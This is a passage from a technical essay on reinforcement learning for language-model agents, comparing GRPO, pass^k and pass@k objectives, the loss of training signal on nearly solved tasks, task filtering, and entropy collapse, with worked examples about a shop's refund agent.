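Groups of eight also remove most of GRPO's preference for nearly solved tasks. At p = 0.99, most groups contain no failure and contribute nothing, which cuts the expected weight from 10.05 to 2.61. As p approaches 1, the weight rises only to √7, or about 2.65. More generally, Zheng (2026) proves in *RL2ML* that if a method scales the successful attempts in a group of N according to how many there were, the weight is a polynomial in p of degree at most N − 1, so it can't grow without limit.

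The pass^8 weight, 8p^7, is one of these polynomials when N is 8. The simplest rule that produces it gives credit only when all eight attempts succeed, but GRPO gets no training signal from groups in which every attempt succeeds.

### When the choice of objective matters

The main objection to this argument is that an agent that always succeeds needs no separate reward for consistency. For a single task, every objective in the table is highest at p = 1, and every weight is positive, so an update that raises p improves them all. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) states this precisely for pass@k. On any single task, pass@k and pass^1 improve fastest in the same direction, and only the length of the step differs. The same algebra holds for pass^k.

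The choice of objective can therefore matter only when something keeps p below 1. This can happen when tasks share parameters and improving one worsens another, when training stops early, or when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

**Competition between tasks.** Barakat and colleagues call two tasks negatively interfering when a small update that helps one harms the other. Pass@k puts heavy weight on rarely solved tasks. If improving those tasks harms the others, training on pass@k can lower pass^1, as happened in some earlier code-generation runs. Pass^k instead puts heavy weight on tasks the agent nearly always solves. Training on average success lowers pass^k only if the harm to those tasks outweighs the gains on others. The example of refunds and address changes was constructed to meet this condition. In Chen and colleagues' runs, average pass^k never fell, though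 competition between tasks may have slowed its rise.

The weights influence which tasks improve first, which matters because training runs often last only a few hundred steps. The effect can be large when a model starts out nearly always wrong. Tajwar and colleagues trained an image classifier with a reward of 1 for the right label. Plain reinforcement learning made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 samples per image, while MaxRL came close to ordinary supervised training. In less extreme conditions the effect can be tiny. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several weightings on grade-school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard method. Both studies measured average success, and the mathematics runs were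 too short to bring many tasks close to p = 1.

Zheng's analysis also gives a way to compare weightings over a short run, holding the length of the update fixed and treating tasks as independent. Under those assumptions, a metric improves fastest when the training weights are proportional to the metric's own weights, which are 8p^7 for pass^8. But sampling noise can cancel the advantage, so the best weighting in practice depends on the metric, how easily each task improves and how noisy the estimates are.

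Some training penalises a model for moving away from its starting behaviour by subtracting β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of that movement, from the reward. For a single task, the average reward minus this penalty is highest when the odds of success are the starting odds times e^(1/β). If the success rate p starts at 0.5 and β is 0.5, training on the average would raise p to 0.88, while training on pass^8 under the same penalty would raise it above 0.999. With a β of 0.1, training on the average reaches 0.9999, so the two objectives give clearly different success rates only when the penalty is strong. Some developers use no penalty. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains coding agents without one.

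### Lost signal as failures become rare

A stronger version of the argument concerns how training could reach p = 1, where all the objectives agree. GRPO learns from a task only when its group of attempts contains both successes and failures. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a group of n attempts does not contain both as p^n + (1−p)^n. When p is high, the second term is negligible, so for a group of eight the probability is close to p^8, which is also the task's pass^8.

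| p | Chance that all eight attempts succeed | Average number of groups needed to see a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 13 |
| 0.999 | 99.2% | 125 |

Learning therefore slows as the remaining errors become rare. Bay and Yearick analyse a simplified model whose only parameter is the log-odds of success. Using GRPO with groups of eight, halving this model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about eight times as many updates as halving it from 10% to 5%. Real tasks share parameters, so practice on one can remove errors on another, but failures still become scarce on each task.

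Changing the objective to pass^8 would not remove this shortage, because its weight is never more than 8, while the chance of seeing a failure keeps shrinking towards zero. Larger groups do help, but the size needed grows as p rises. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 11 attempts to deliver 95% of the large-group signal at p = 0.5, 36 at p = 0.9, and 69 at p = 0.95.

Lost signal better explains unreliability in agents that have nearly mastered their training tasks but sometimes fail on new ones than in agents that still fail often in training. At p = 0.8, pass^8 is only 17%, but 83% of groups still contain a failure, so the agent has plenty to learn from. Lost signal can't explain why GRPO failed to raise Qwen3-8B's average success in telecom, because an agent that fails most attempts seldom produces an all-correct group.

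Training sets do reach that point, sometimes quickly. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 mathematics problems with eight attempts at each. The share of problems solved on all eight attempts rose from near zero to more than half within 50 steps and then settled at about 75%, leaving roughly 3,000 problems that the model could still learn from. At step 250, it failed all eight attempts on only about 5% of the problems.

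Tool use shows a similar pattern. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained two small Qwen models to call tools, one on single requests and the other on steps from longer conversations. In both runs, only about 20% of the prompts produced any difference in reward.

### How common practice treats solved tasks

Developers see all-correct groups mainly as wasted computing time. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, handles them with dynamic sampling, in which the trainer samples more tasks than a batch needs, drops every group that is all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

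Dropping a group after sampling it loses no reward signal and leaves the relative weights of the other tasks unchanged. It can also improve consistency, as it did in the airline runs by Gao and colleagues. But the trainer still has to generate the attempts, and at p = 0.99 it samples about 13 groups for each usable one.

To avoid this cost, many developers stop sampling solved tasks or sample them less often, and then training can miss failures that would have occurred:

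- Liu, Qian and colleagues skip a prompt if every attempt at it succeeded in the last one or two passes through the data.
- *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training models for operations research, describes a run that cut the number of attempts from eight to two if all had succeeded on the previous visit. At p = 0.95 this lowers the chance of seeing a failure from 34% to 10%.
- *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) recommends permanently removing a task once its success rate reaches 0.9. Such a task can still have a pass^8 of only 43%.
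- *ReNCE* (2026) removes tasks permanently above 0.8, where pass^8 can be as low as 17%. From the remaining tasks it uses only groups in which at least half the attempts failed.

Liu, Qian and colleagues tested how safe their skipping rule is and found that after a prompt had an all-correct group, its next group was also all correct more than 80% of the time for single requests and more than 90% of the time for conversation steps. Skipping is therefore efficient, and their changes, which also included training on fewer attempts per prompt, reached the same performance 1.7 and 2.6 times faster. But up to one in five of the solved single requests, and up to one in ten of the solved conversation steps, would have had a failure in the next group, and these rare errors keep pass^k down.

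Other methods steer training towards tasks that the model solves about half the time. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps tasks with success rates in a range such as 0.25 to 0.75, and beats plain GRPO with fewer than half the updates. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies agent training, ranks tasks by the variance of their rewards. When rewards are either 0 or 1, this variance is greatest at 50% success. Luo and colleagues give less weight to successful attempts at tasks they classify as too easy.

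These methods have good reasons to aim for the middle. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues list four measures of how informative a group is:

- the entropy of the reward, meaning how uncertain success is before the attempt
- the chance that the group contains both successes and failures
- the total size of the attempts' scores when each is compared with the average of the others
- the number of success–failure pairs.

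All four peak at 50%. A group split four to four contains 16 pairs, while one split seven to one contains only 7.

Tasks with middling success rates are the best for learning quickly, but improving them slightly adds almost nothing to pass^8, which is only 0.4% for a task with a success rate of 0.5. Training on such tasks raises pass^8 substantially only if their success rates eventually get close to 1, and a rule that removes tasks at 0.8 or 0.9 takes away the most direct way to get them there. Training on harder tasks can still improve the removed ones. None of the results reported for these filters measures every-attempt success, so the size of the loss is unknown.

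### Making solved tasks informative again

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues change the starting point of tasks that are too easy or too hard, rather than only choosing tasks near 50%. When only one or two of eight attempts succeed, the next attempts begin partway through a successful one. When six or seven succeed, the next attempts begin partway through a failed one, which makes the task harder. For a coding agent, the system repeats the saved actions to recreate the files and the conversation, and the agent continues from there. A controller adjusts how much of the old attempt to repeat until about half the new attempts succeed. When all eight attempts succeed, there is no failed attempt to reuse, so the method discards the group.

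Handicapping the easy tasks sped up training more than changing the hard ones. In a mathematics run with a 4-billion-parameter model, ordinary training took 211 steps to reach its best training score. Changing only the hard tasks reduced this to 186 steps, and changing both hard and easy tasks reduced it to 110. The model could therefore still learn a lot from tasks it had nearly solved. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the full method raised the best average success of a 14-billion-parameter agent from 27.4% to 29.5% and reached 27.4% in half the time.

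The handicap may help the agent recover from mistakes more than it helps the agent avoid them, because training updates the model only on what follows the repeated actions. If a failed refund began with the agent opening the wrong order, the agent would practise noticing and correcting that mistake, but this part of the training would not make it less likely to open the wrong order.

Xu and colleagues use a program to make easy problems harder by joining them, so that a model needs the numerical answer to one problem to solve the next. If the first answer is 7 and the second problem contains the number 1, the program calls the first answer X, replaces the 1 with Y, and adds that Y is 6 less than X. The final answer is still the second problem's original answer. On a sample of test problems, joining them cut the share that one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved on every attempt from 81.5%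 to 41.4%.

Joining tasks restores training signal because small error rates compound. If the model solves each of two problems 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it solves both about 90% of the time. The chance that all eight attempts in a group succeed falls from 66% to 44%. Training also comes closer to rewarding consistency, since the model must get both parts right. A shop could do the same by training its agent with simulated customers who want a refund and an address change in one conversation.

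In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base had an average success rate of 31.4% over six benchmarks after training on joined problems, compared with 28.1% after training on the originals. It still averaged 30.3% when the numbers of training problems were equal. Moving on to chains of three problems raised the average to 36.4%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, joined problems raised the average from 29.2% to 39.7%. The benchmarks are mostly much harder than the training problems, so these gains reflect greater ability and are weak evidence about whether the model stopped making occasional mistakes on easy ones.

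Another way to create differences among correct attempts is to score how they reached the answer. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to label each step of a correct solution as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. Wrong answers get no reward, and correct attempts get more reward if they have more useful steps, so a group in which every attempt is correct can still produce an update. Adding this as a second stage of training raised average accuracy by 0.5 points on one training set and 2.4 on another, and shortened the solutions on both. The approach could suit an agent that reaches the right result carelessly, such as by issuing a refund before checking the order, if the second model detects the carelessness.

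Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of lost signal in *Save Your Saturated Data*. They trained two Qwen3 models only on mathematics problems that the models had already solved in all eight attempts. Each figure is the average over eight benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning and following instructions.

| Training on solved problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
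| Plain GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| GRPO with deliberately wrong attempts | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| GRPO with two imaginary zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| GRPO with three imaginary zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |

Plain GRPO gained less than a point on the smaller model and three on the larger. Eight successes in a row don't prove that p is 1, so some later groups would have contained a failure and produced an update. Yang and colleagues then replaced two of the eight attempts with solutions they had told the model to get wrong. This gave the best average for both models, which supports the claim that missing failures were holding training back, rather than a lack of anything left to learn. But an agent's unprompted mistakes may differ from those it makes on request, so a model that learns to avoid the requested ones could still send a refund to the wrong card.

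The last two rows test whether training needs real failures. Yang and colleagues added imaginary rewards of zero when computing the group's mean and standard deviation, which gives all eight successes the same positive score. This method is close to the simplest rule for pass^8, which credits attempts only when the whole group succeeds. Adding zeros helped the smaller model, but adding two left the larger one almost three points below where it started. In these runs, making successful attempts more likely worked less reliably than contrasting them with failed ones.

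## Rewards that pay for repeated success

If pass^k stays low because training rewards average success, rewarding repeated success should raise it. Almost anything that raises average success also raises pass^k, so a fair test compares agents with equal pass^1. If two agents both succeed on 70% of attempts, the one trained for repeated success should have the higher pass^4.

### An update for pass^k

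On a single task, the gradient of pass^k is k p^(k−1) times the gradient of p. The trainer doesn't know p but can estimate p^(k−1) from the group. Take one successful attempt in a group of n with c successes. The other n − 1 attempts include c − 1 successes, so if the trainer picks k − 1 of them at random, the chance that all of them succeeded is C(c−1,k−1) / C(n−1,k−1). Each success therefore gets a weight of

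k C(c−1,k−1) / C(n−1,k−1)

and each failure gets zero. Averaged over many groups, this gives exactly the gradient of p^k. Thrampoulidis and colleagues give the corresponding update for pass@k, which uses the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all failed.

With n = 8 and k = 4, there are 35 ways to choose three companions for an attempt from the other seven. If seven of the eight attempts succeeded, 20 of the 35 choices for each success contain only successes, so each success has a weight of 4 × 20/35, or 2.29. If four succeeded, only one choice contains only successes, and the weight is 4 × 1/35, or 0.11. If three or fewer succeeded, the weight is zero because no success has three successful companions. Training on average success would give every success a weight of 1 in all three cases.

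In practice, trainers subtract a baseline to reduce noise. A simple baseline is the success rate of the other attempts in the group. The trainer subtracts it from the attempt's own reward of 1 or 0, then multiplies the result by k and the companions' chance. The table gives the resulting scores for pass^4 and, with the same baseline, for average success.

| Successes in 8 | Pass^4, no baseline: each success | Pass^4: each success | Pass^4: each failure | Average: each success | Average: each failure |
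|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.00 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 7 | 2.29 | +0.33 | −4.00 | +0.14 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 1.14 | +0.33 | −1.96 | +0.29 | −0.86 |
| 5 | 0.46 | +0.20 | −0.82 | +0.43 | −0.71 |
| 4 | 0.11 | +0.07 | −0.26 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | +0.71 | −0.43 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.86 | −0.29 |

Training on pass^4 would largely abandon hard tasks. The shop's address changes succeed 30% of the time, so about four in five groups of eight attempts contain three or fewer successes, which earn no credit. At a 10% success rate, this happens in 99.5% of groups. Larger groups would not help, because the expected weight at success rate p is 4p³ for any group size, which is 0.11 at p = 0.3 and 0.004 at p = 0.1. Ordinary training already has a milder version of this problem. *POPE* (2026), a paper on training models to solve hard problems, describes a loop in which the model keeps sharpening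 on easy problems and stops learning on those where every attempt fails.

The model also still learns nothing from an all-correct group. Without a baseline, each attempt in the group gets a weight of 4, the largest in the table, but the resulting updates have no useful direction. Making those eight attempts more likely takes probability from other attempts that would nearly all have succeeded too, and over many groups the changes cancel out. The baseline removes these updates and their noise. Training on pass^4 does strengthen the response to failures, giving a lone failure a score of −4 instead of −1. With k = 8 and groups of eight, only groups with exactly seven successes would produce an update, and it would apply only to the one failure.

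The change would be easy to make. Thrampoulidis and colleagues give a recipe for training on any smooth function F of the success rate p. It multiplies GRPO's scores by F′(p)√(p(1−p)), using the group's success rate in place of p. For pass^4, F′(p) is 4p³. This version is slightly biased, but it keeps a small weight on groups with three or fewer successes. The details of the scoring could still matter, since *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that some earlier estimators for a generalised pass@k can overestimate the scores.

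### When improving one task harms another

Training on pass@k favours hard tasks, and it can lower pass^1 when improving those tasks makes the model worse at the others. Barakat and colleagues give each task an agreement score, which is positive if a small update that improves the task also raises average success, and negative if the update lowers it. They prove that if the pass@k-weighted average of these scores is negative, a small enough pass@k training step raises pass@k and lowers pass^1.

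Barakat and colleagues measured the scores on competition mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, using 464 easy problems (success rate above 85%) and 86 hard ones (below 10%). The scores were mostly positive on the easy problems and negative on the hard ones. The unweighted mean was +0.0028, but the mean with pass@k weights was −0.0011. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on pass@8 five times. Averaged over the five runs, pass@8 on 500 held-out problems rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass^1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%.

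The same algebra suggests that training on pass^k could lower pass^1, because pass^k favours nearly solved tasks and improving those may harm the rest. This is an inference, not a result from their paper. In the shop, practising refunds until they almost never fail might make the agent too ready to treat other requests as refunds, so that it handles address changes worse.

The easy problems in Barakat and colleagues' mathematics sample had positive scores, so a pass^k update would probably have raised pass^1 too. But easy problems made up 84% of that sample, so they largely determined the average they were compared with. In a training set of mostly hard tasks, the few easy ones could conflict with the average. Barakat and colleagues studied only mathematics and code, so their measurements don't show which case applies to agents.

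### Risk-averse objectives

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a common objective in risk-averse training, is a poor substitute for pass^k when rewards are 1 and 0. CVaR is the average result over the worst share of cases, such as the worst 20%. On a single task, it adds little to training on average success. If an agent fails 10% of its attempts, half of the worst 20% are failures, and CVaR improves only if the agent fails less often, which average success also rewards. If it fails 30%, the worst 20% are all failures, and a small improvement leaves CVaR unchanged. Across tasks, the worst cases come mainly from tasks the agent seldom solves, whereas pass^k depends mostly on those it nearly always solves.

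*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adapts risk aversion to training on outcomes. Because one question yields a reward of only 1 or 0, the method bundles five questions, takes one answer to each, and adds up the rewards. Bundles with totals above the 80th percentile get a score of zero. The others get negative scores, with an extra penalty below the 20th percentile.

After training with this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.7% on six hard mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO. The method beat GRPO by about a point on both a coding test and a geometry test with diagrams. None of the tests involved agents, and the results are for pass^1 and pass@k, not pass^k.

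Ren and colleagues intend the method to favour hard questions, but it appears to give every question equal weight in expectation, leaving aside clipping, as training on average success does. A question's answer adds 0 or 1 to the bundle's total, and how much that point matters depends on the other four questions. Since the bundles are random, those other questions are the same on average for hard and easy questions. The method also kept the model's entropy much higher than GRPO did, which may explain more of the gain. Either way, its results can't show what rewarding repeated success would do. A bundle of k attempts at the same task, rewarded only if all of them succeed, would be a closer test, because its expected reward is p^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds.

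The one risk-averse experiment on agents is weak evidence. Ma, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk*, trained agents to extract information, compare prices and fill in forms on websites. Adding budget limits and a CVaR penalty raised task completion from 72.3% to 80.5% and cut the failure rate from 18.2% to 12.5%. But the penalty for failure was also about twice as high in the CVaR condition as in the unconstrained one, so the gain can't be credited to risk aversion alone. The reported rates are also averages, which don't show whether the same tasks succeeded every time.

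Risk-averse training also requires choosing how large a share of bad cases to count. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model that can switch between CVaR levels afterward, but notes that there is no generally accepted way to choose the level. With pass^k, a developer could at least base k on how many times in a row a customer needs the agent to succeed.

### Penalising failure more than once

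Average success depends only on the mean of each task's failure rate, f = 1 − p. *Beyond the Mean* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces multi-moment policy optimisation, which minimises the sum of the means of f, f², f³ and so on up to f^T, for a chosen T. This is equivalent to minimising the expected number of attempts until the first success, with attempts capped at T + 1.

A reward for quick first success gives more weight to hard tasks. With T = 8, the weight is about 22 for a task with a success rate of 0.1, 3.9 for one at 0.5 and 1.02 for one at 0.99. Zhang and colleagues report that the method beat strong baselines on five mathematics benchmarks. They did not test it on agents, and they compared it with average success, pass@k and MaxRL, but not with pass^k.

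At equal pass^1, this objective favours the less consistent agent. The two agents that average 0.8 show this. One has the same odds on every task, and the other always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. With T = 2, the first has a total of 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24 and the second 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.40. Lower is better, so the objective favours the first agent, even though its pass^2 is 0.64 and the second's is 0.80. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that their family of objectives favours balanced success rates across problems. Balance is a sensible aim for solving new problems, but it lowers pass^k unless the average rises enough to compensate.

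### Rewarding agreement between attempts

A trainer can also reward attempts for resembling each other. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics with a method called RoAR. RoAR measures how similar each solution is to all the others in its group, combining similarity of meaning with overlap in wording. It adds the average similarity to the solution's reward only if the final answer is correct.

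The idea came from an audit of correct solutions by a model trained with GRPO. For each of 126 problems, human annotators read the correct solution that agreed most with the other correct ones and the one that agreed least. They found unresolved errors or insufficient support for the answer in 22% of the first group and 35% of the second. A solution that differs from the rest is therefore somewhat more likely to have reached the right answer by luck, and its method may well fail on another attempt if so.

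In the main run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RoAR averaged 55.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.5% with GRPO. Over three training runs of each method, the gain was much smaller, from 51.6% to 53.4%, with standard deviations of about two points. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 74.7% to 76.1%. When Son and colleagues also gave the bonus to wrong answers, the average in the main setting fell from 55.5% to 51.9%.

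The bonus can also produce an update from an all-correct group, because solutions with the same final answer can still agree with one another to different degrees. That makes RoAR the closest of these mathematics methods to a reward for repeated success. But its main results are pass^1 and pass@4, which don't show whether solutions became correct every time, and it wasn't tested on agents. Agents might also need a different measure of similarity, since two refund conversations can be almost identical except for the card number.

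In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained agents to act consistently across runs, without requiring them to succeed. A language model judges whether the actions in two runs are equivalent, contradictory or neither. A small network then learns to predict how much two runs from the same point will disagree from there on, and GRPO trains the agent to minimize the predicted disagreement.

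They tested Qwen2.5 agents on eight τ²-Bench tasks and eight from ToolSandbox, another test of tool use, running each task eight times. On τ²-Bench, rewarding agreement raised the 3-billion-parameter agent's pass^1 from 9.4% to 15.6% and its pass^3 from 0.3% to 3.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations reached the same pass^1 and a higher pass^3, 5.4%. This comes close to the comparison at equal pass^1. With only eight tasks, the difference in pass^3 means little, but there is no sign here that rewarding agreement brought extra every-attempt success.

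An agent's runs can become more consistent without succeeding more often. On ToolSandbox, training cut measured disagreement between the 7-billion-parameter agent's runs by about half, yet pass^1 fell from 29.7% to 25.0% and pass^3 stayed at 28.6%. Pass^3 cannot exceed pass^1 on the same tasks, so the two figures probably cover different sets of tasks. On one τ²-Bench task, the 7-billion-parameter agent failed more often after training.

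Failed attempts can agree with each other too. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a study of how to judge an agent's uncertainty, compared pairs of attempts at the same τ²-Bench tasks. On one measure of agreement, pairs of successful attempts scored 0.95 and pairs of failed attempts scored 0.40. Agreement is therefore a useful sign of success, but an agent rewarded for agreement alone can earn that reward by repeating the same mistake.

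### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to train an agent directly on pass^k. Abichandani and colleagues observe that evaluators use the metric to report consistency, not to enforce it. The central prediction of the average-success argument, that training on pass^k would yield a higher pass^k at equal pass^1, therefore remains untested for agents.

Results from mathematics are a partial substitute. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) reports worst@32, the lowest score among 32 answers to each problem, averaged over problems. If every answer scores 1 or 0, this is pass^32. The paper's method adjusts the training scores of passages where the model is confident, based on whether the answers are correct. It raised worst@32 by 6.1 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7.8 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training can therefore raise even this strict measure. However,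 the method doesn't reward repeated success, and the gains support the argument only to the extent that they exceed what higher average success would produce.

Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of an agent from the same checkpoint, on the same tasks and with the same number of attempts. One copy would train on average success, one with GRPO and one on pass^4. GRPO needs its own copy because it already gives extra weight to nearly solved tasks. The researchers would then compare versions with equal pass^1 on new tasks. They should also track the hard tasks separately, since a pass^4 reward could improve the overall figure without improving results on those tasks.

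If training on pass^k gave a disappointing result, another method might still raise pass^k, because training on a metric is not always the best way to raise it. Tajwar and colleagues compared MaxRL with a method that trains directly on pass@16, and MaxRL did better at every k they measured, including 16. A pass^k update might similarly do worse than a method that gives more signal early in training.

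The shape of p^k also makes it a difficult objective to start training on. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, developed a version of GRPO for objectives that are not simple averages of rewards. They prove that it converges to the best solution for methods that keep the best of several answers, as pass@k does. The proof relies on each increase in p adding less to the objective as p rises. Under p^k each increase adds more, so the guarantee does not carry over, and an agent that starts with a low p has almost no gradient to learn from.

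Raising k during training might avoid this. Zhang and colleagues note that some pass@k methods work better when k changes during a run. For pass^k, a trainer could start with k = 1, which is ordinary average success, and increase k once the agent solves most tasks more than half the time. Rabanser and colleagues warn that training for consistency may conflict with the exploration an agent needs to find new strategies. Raising k gradually might also ease this conflict, because the agent would do most of its exploring before the reward began to favour repeated success.

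## The argument that training sharpens behaviour without removing errors

A model that trains on its own attempts can only reinforce what it already sometimes does, and most of its attempts follow its existing habits. Suppose the shop's agent usually checks an order's status before refunding it, but usually fails to apply the rule that sale items can't be returned. After training, it may do both almost every time. On this explanation, pass^k stays low because training on outcomes strengthens the agent's habits without replacing the bad ones.

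### Why entropy falls

In the earlier example, the agent has a 90% chance of checking the order and a 10% chance of refunding it straight away, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If checking leads to more successes, its tokens get positive scores more often than negative ones. An update then raises the chance of checking to perhaps 95%, and entropy falls to 0.20. If refunding straight away were the better choice, training would raise its probability from 10%, and entropy would rise until the two choices were equally likely, then fall.

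Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, give a general rule. For a small update, and assuming that changes to one token's probability don't interfere with another's, the change in entropy at one point in an attempt is roughly proportional to

−E[A × L × π]

Here π is the probability of a possible next token, A is its score, and L is its log-probability minus the average log-probability. Entropy falls when training rewards tokens that were already likely or penalises unlikely ones, and rises when it does the opposite. Cui and colleagues derived a similar relation between reward and entropy in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), using a simplified model with a separate parameter for each option. Pretrained models tend to give better tokens a higher probability, so training mostly rewards likely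 tokens and entropy mostly falls.

Jin and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments on mathematics, that tokens with positive scores are the main cause of the collapse in entropy. Entropy fell faster when the trainer made several updates from the same batch of attempts, and it ended lower when the training problems were less varied. It also fell, though by less, on prompts outside mathematics, so sharpening can spread to tasks on which the model never received a reward.

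The process reinforces itself even when several approaches are equally good. Suppose the agent finds the order by email address in 60% of attempts and by order number in 30%, both of which always work, and makes an error in the other 10%. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the mean reward is 0.9. In a simple model with one adjustable preference per approach, an average update changes each preference by the approach's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the mean. The preference for using the email address therefore rises by 0.06, twice the 0.03 rise for the order number, so the more common approach becomes more common still. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, add that this is hard to undo, because an approach that has become rare seldom appears in a group and so is rarely rewarded.

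Collapse also makes models more confident in their mistakes. Before training, the model Jin and colleagues used generally gave its correct answers a higher probability than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. Adding a term that sped up the collapse increased this overconfidence, and adding one that slowed the collapse reduced it.

### A worked example

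Suppose an agent faces two tasks, each with one right and one wrong behaviour. It chooses the right behaviour with probability 0.6 on the first task and 0.4 on the second. Suppose also that sharpening raises every probability to the fourth power and rescales each pair to add up to 1. On the first task, 0.6^4 is 0.1296 and 0.4^4 is 0.0256, so the probability of the right behaviour rises to 0.1296/0.1552, or 0.835. On the second task, it falls to 0.165.

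| | p on first task | p on second task | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| After sharpening | 0.835 | 0.165 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Complete collapse | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sharpening tripled pass^4, but it did not change the average or correct the agent's preferred behaviour on any task. As sharpening continues, pass^k approaches the share of tasks on which that preferred behaviour is right, and the agent fails the other tasks on every attempt.

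The average can rise too. If the agent favours the right behaviour on three quarters of its tasks, the same operation raises pass^1 from 0.55 to 0.67 and pass^4 from 0.10 to 0.36. That would look like a successful training run, but further sharpening could never raise pass^4 above 0.75. For a choice between single tokens, sampling at a temperature of 0.25 has exactly the same effect as raising probabilities to the fourth power, and it requires no training.

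In real training, unlike in this example, the reward discourages wrong habits. On a training task with a p of 0.4, all eight attempts fail in fewer than 2% of groups. Almost all the other groups contain both successes and failures, so the right behaviour becomes more likely with training and should eventually become the most likely. A wrong habit is likely to survive only on new tasks, on tasks so hard that every attempt in the group fails, and in mistakes that the automatic check misses, because the reward can't correct it there.

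### What collapse can't explain

If an agent's behaviour collapsed completely, its success probability p on each task would be 0 or 1, and pass^k would equal pass^1. Collapse could therefore explain an agent that stops improving at, say, 60% and fails the same tasks in the same way each time. The navigation agent that kept requesting a route to the wrong temple came close to this. But an agent that gets the lamp refund right on six of eight attempts hasn't collapsed on that task, and sharpening its behaviour further would make it more consistent.

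Entropy collapse is usually far from complete, even when entropy per token looks low. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. Their best checkpoints had lost 64% of the model's entropy, which left about 0.05 nats per token. Over an attempt of 1,000 tokens, that adds up to about 50 nats, as much uncertainty as some 70 coin tosses. Much of this is presumably harmless variation in wording, but a small part may affect whether a refund goes to the right card. In tests with a simulated user, the user's behaviour adds further variation.

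Sharpening should therefore produce a low ceiling and a small consistency gap. In the τ²-Bench runs described earlier, training mostly left the remaining failures about as scattered across tasks as before, whereas strong sharpening would have made them less scattered.

### Whether trained models can solve fewer problems

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after outcome-rewarded training, with up to hundreds of attempts per problem. Most of the mathematics models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts grew, the untrained models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva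 benchmark, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it solved on fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. They conclude that training makes a model better at finding some of the solutions it could already produce, but no longer able to produce others.

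The evidence for many reported crossovers may be weaker than it looks. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. Yang counted a crossover only when there was clear evidence that the trained model was ahead at some small k and behind at some larger k. Only one of the nine models narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested.

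Limits on answer length also distort the comparison, because untrained models write longer answers. One untrained model hit an 8,000-token limit on 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version. On 1,060 fresh competition problems with a 32,000-token limit, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters still scored lower than their untrained versions at large k, but two with 7 billion did not.

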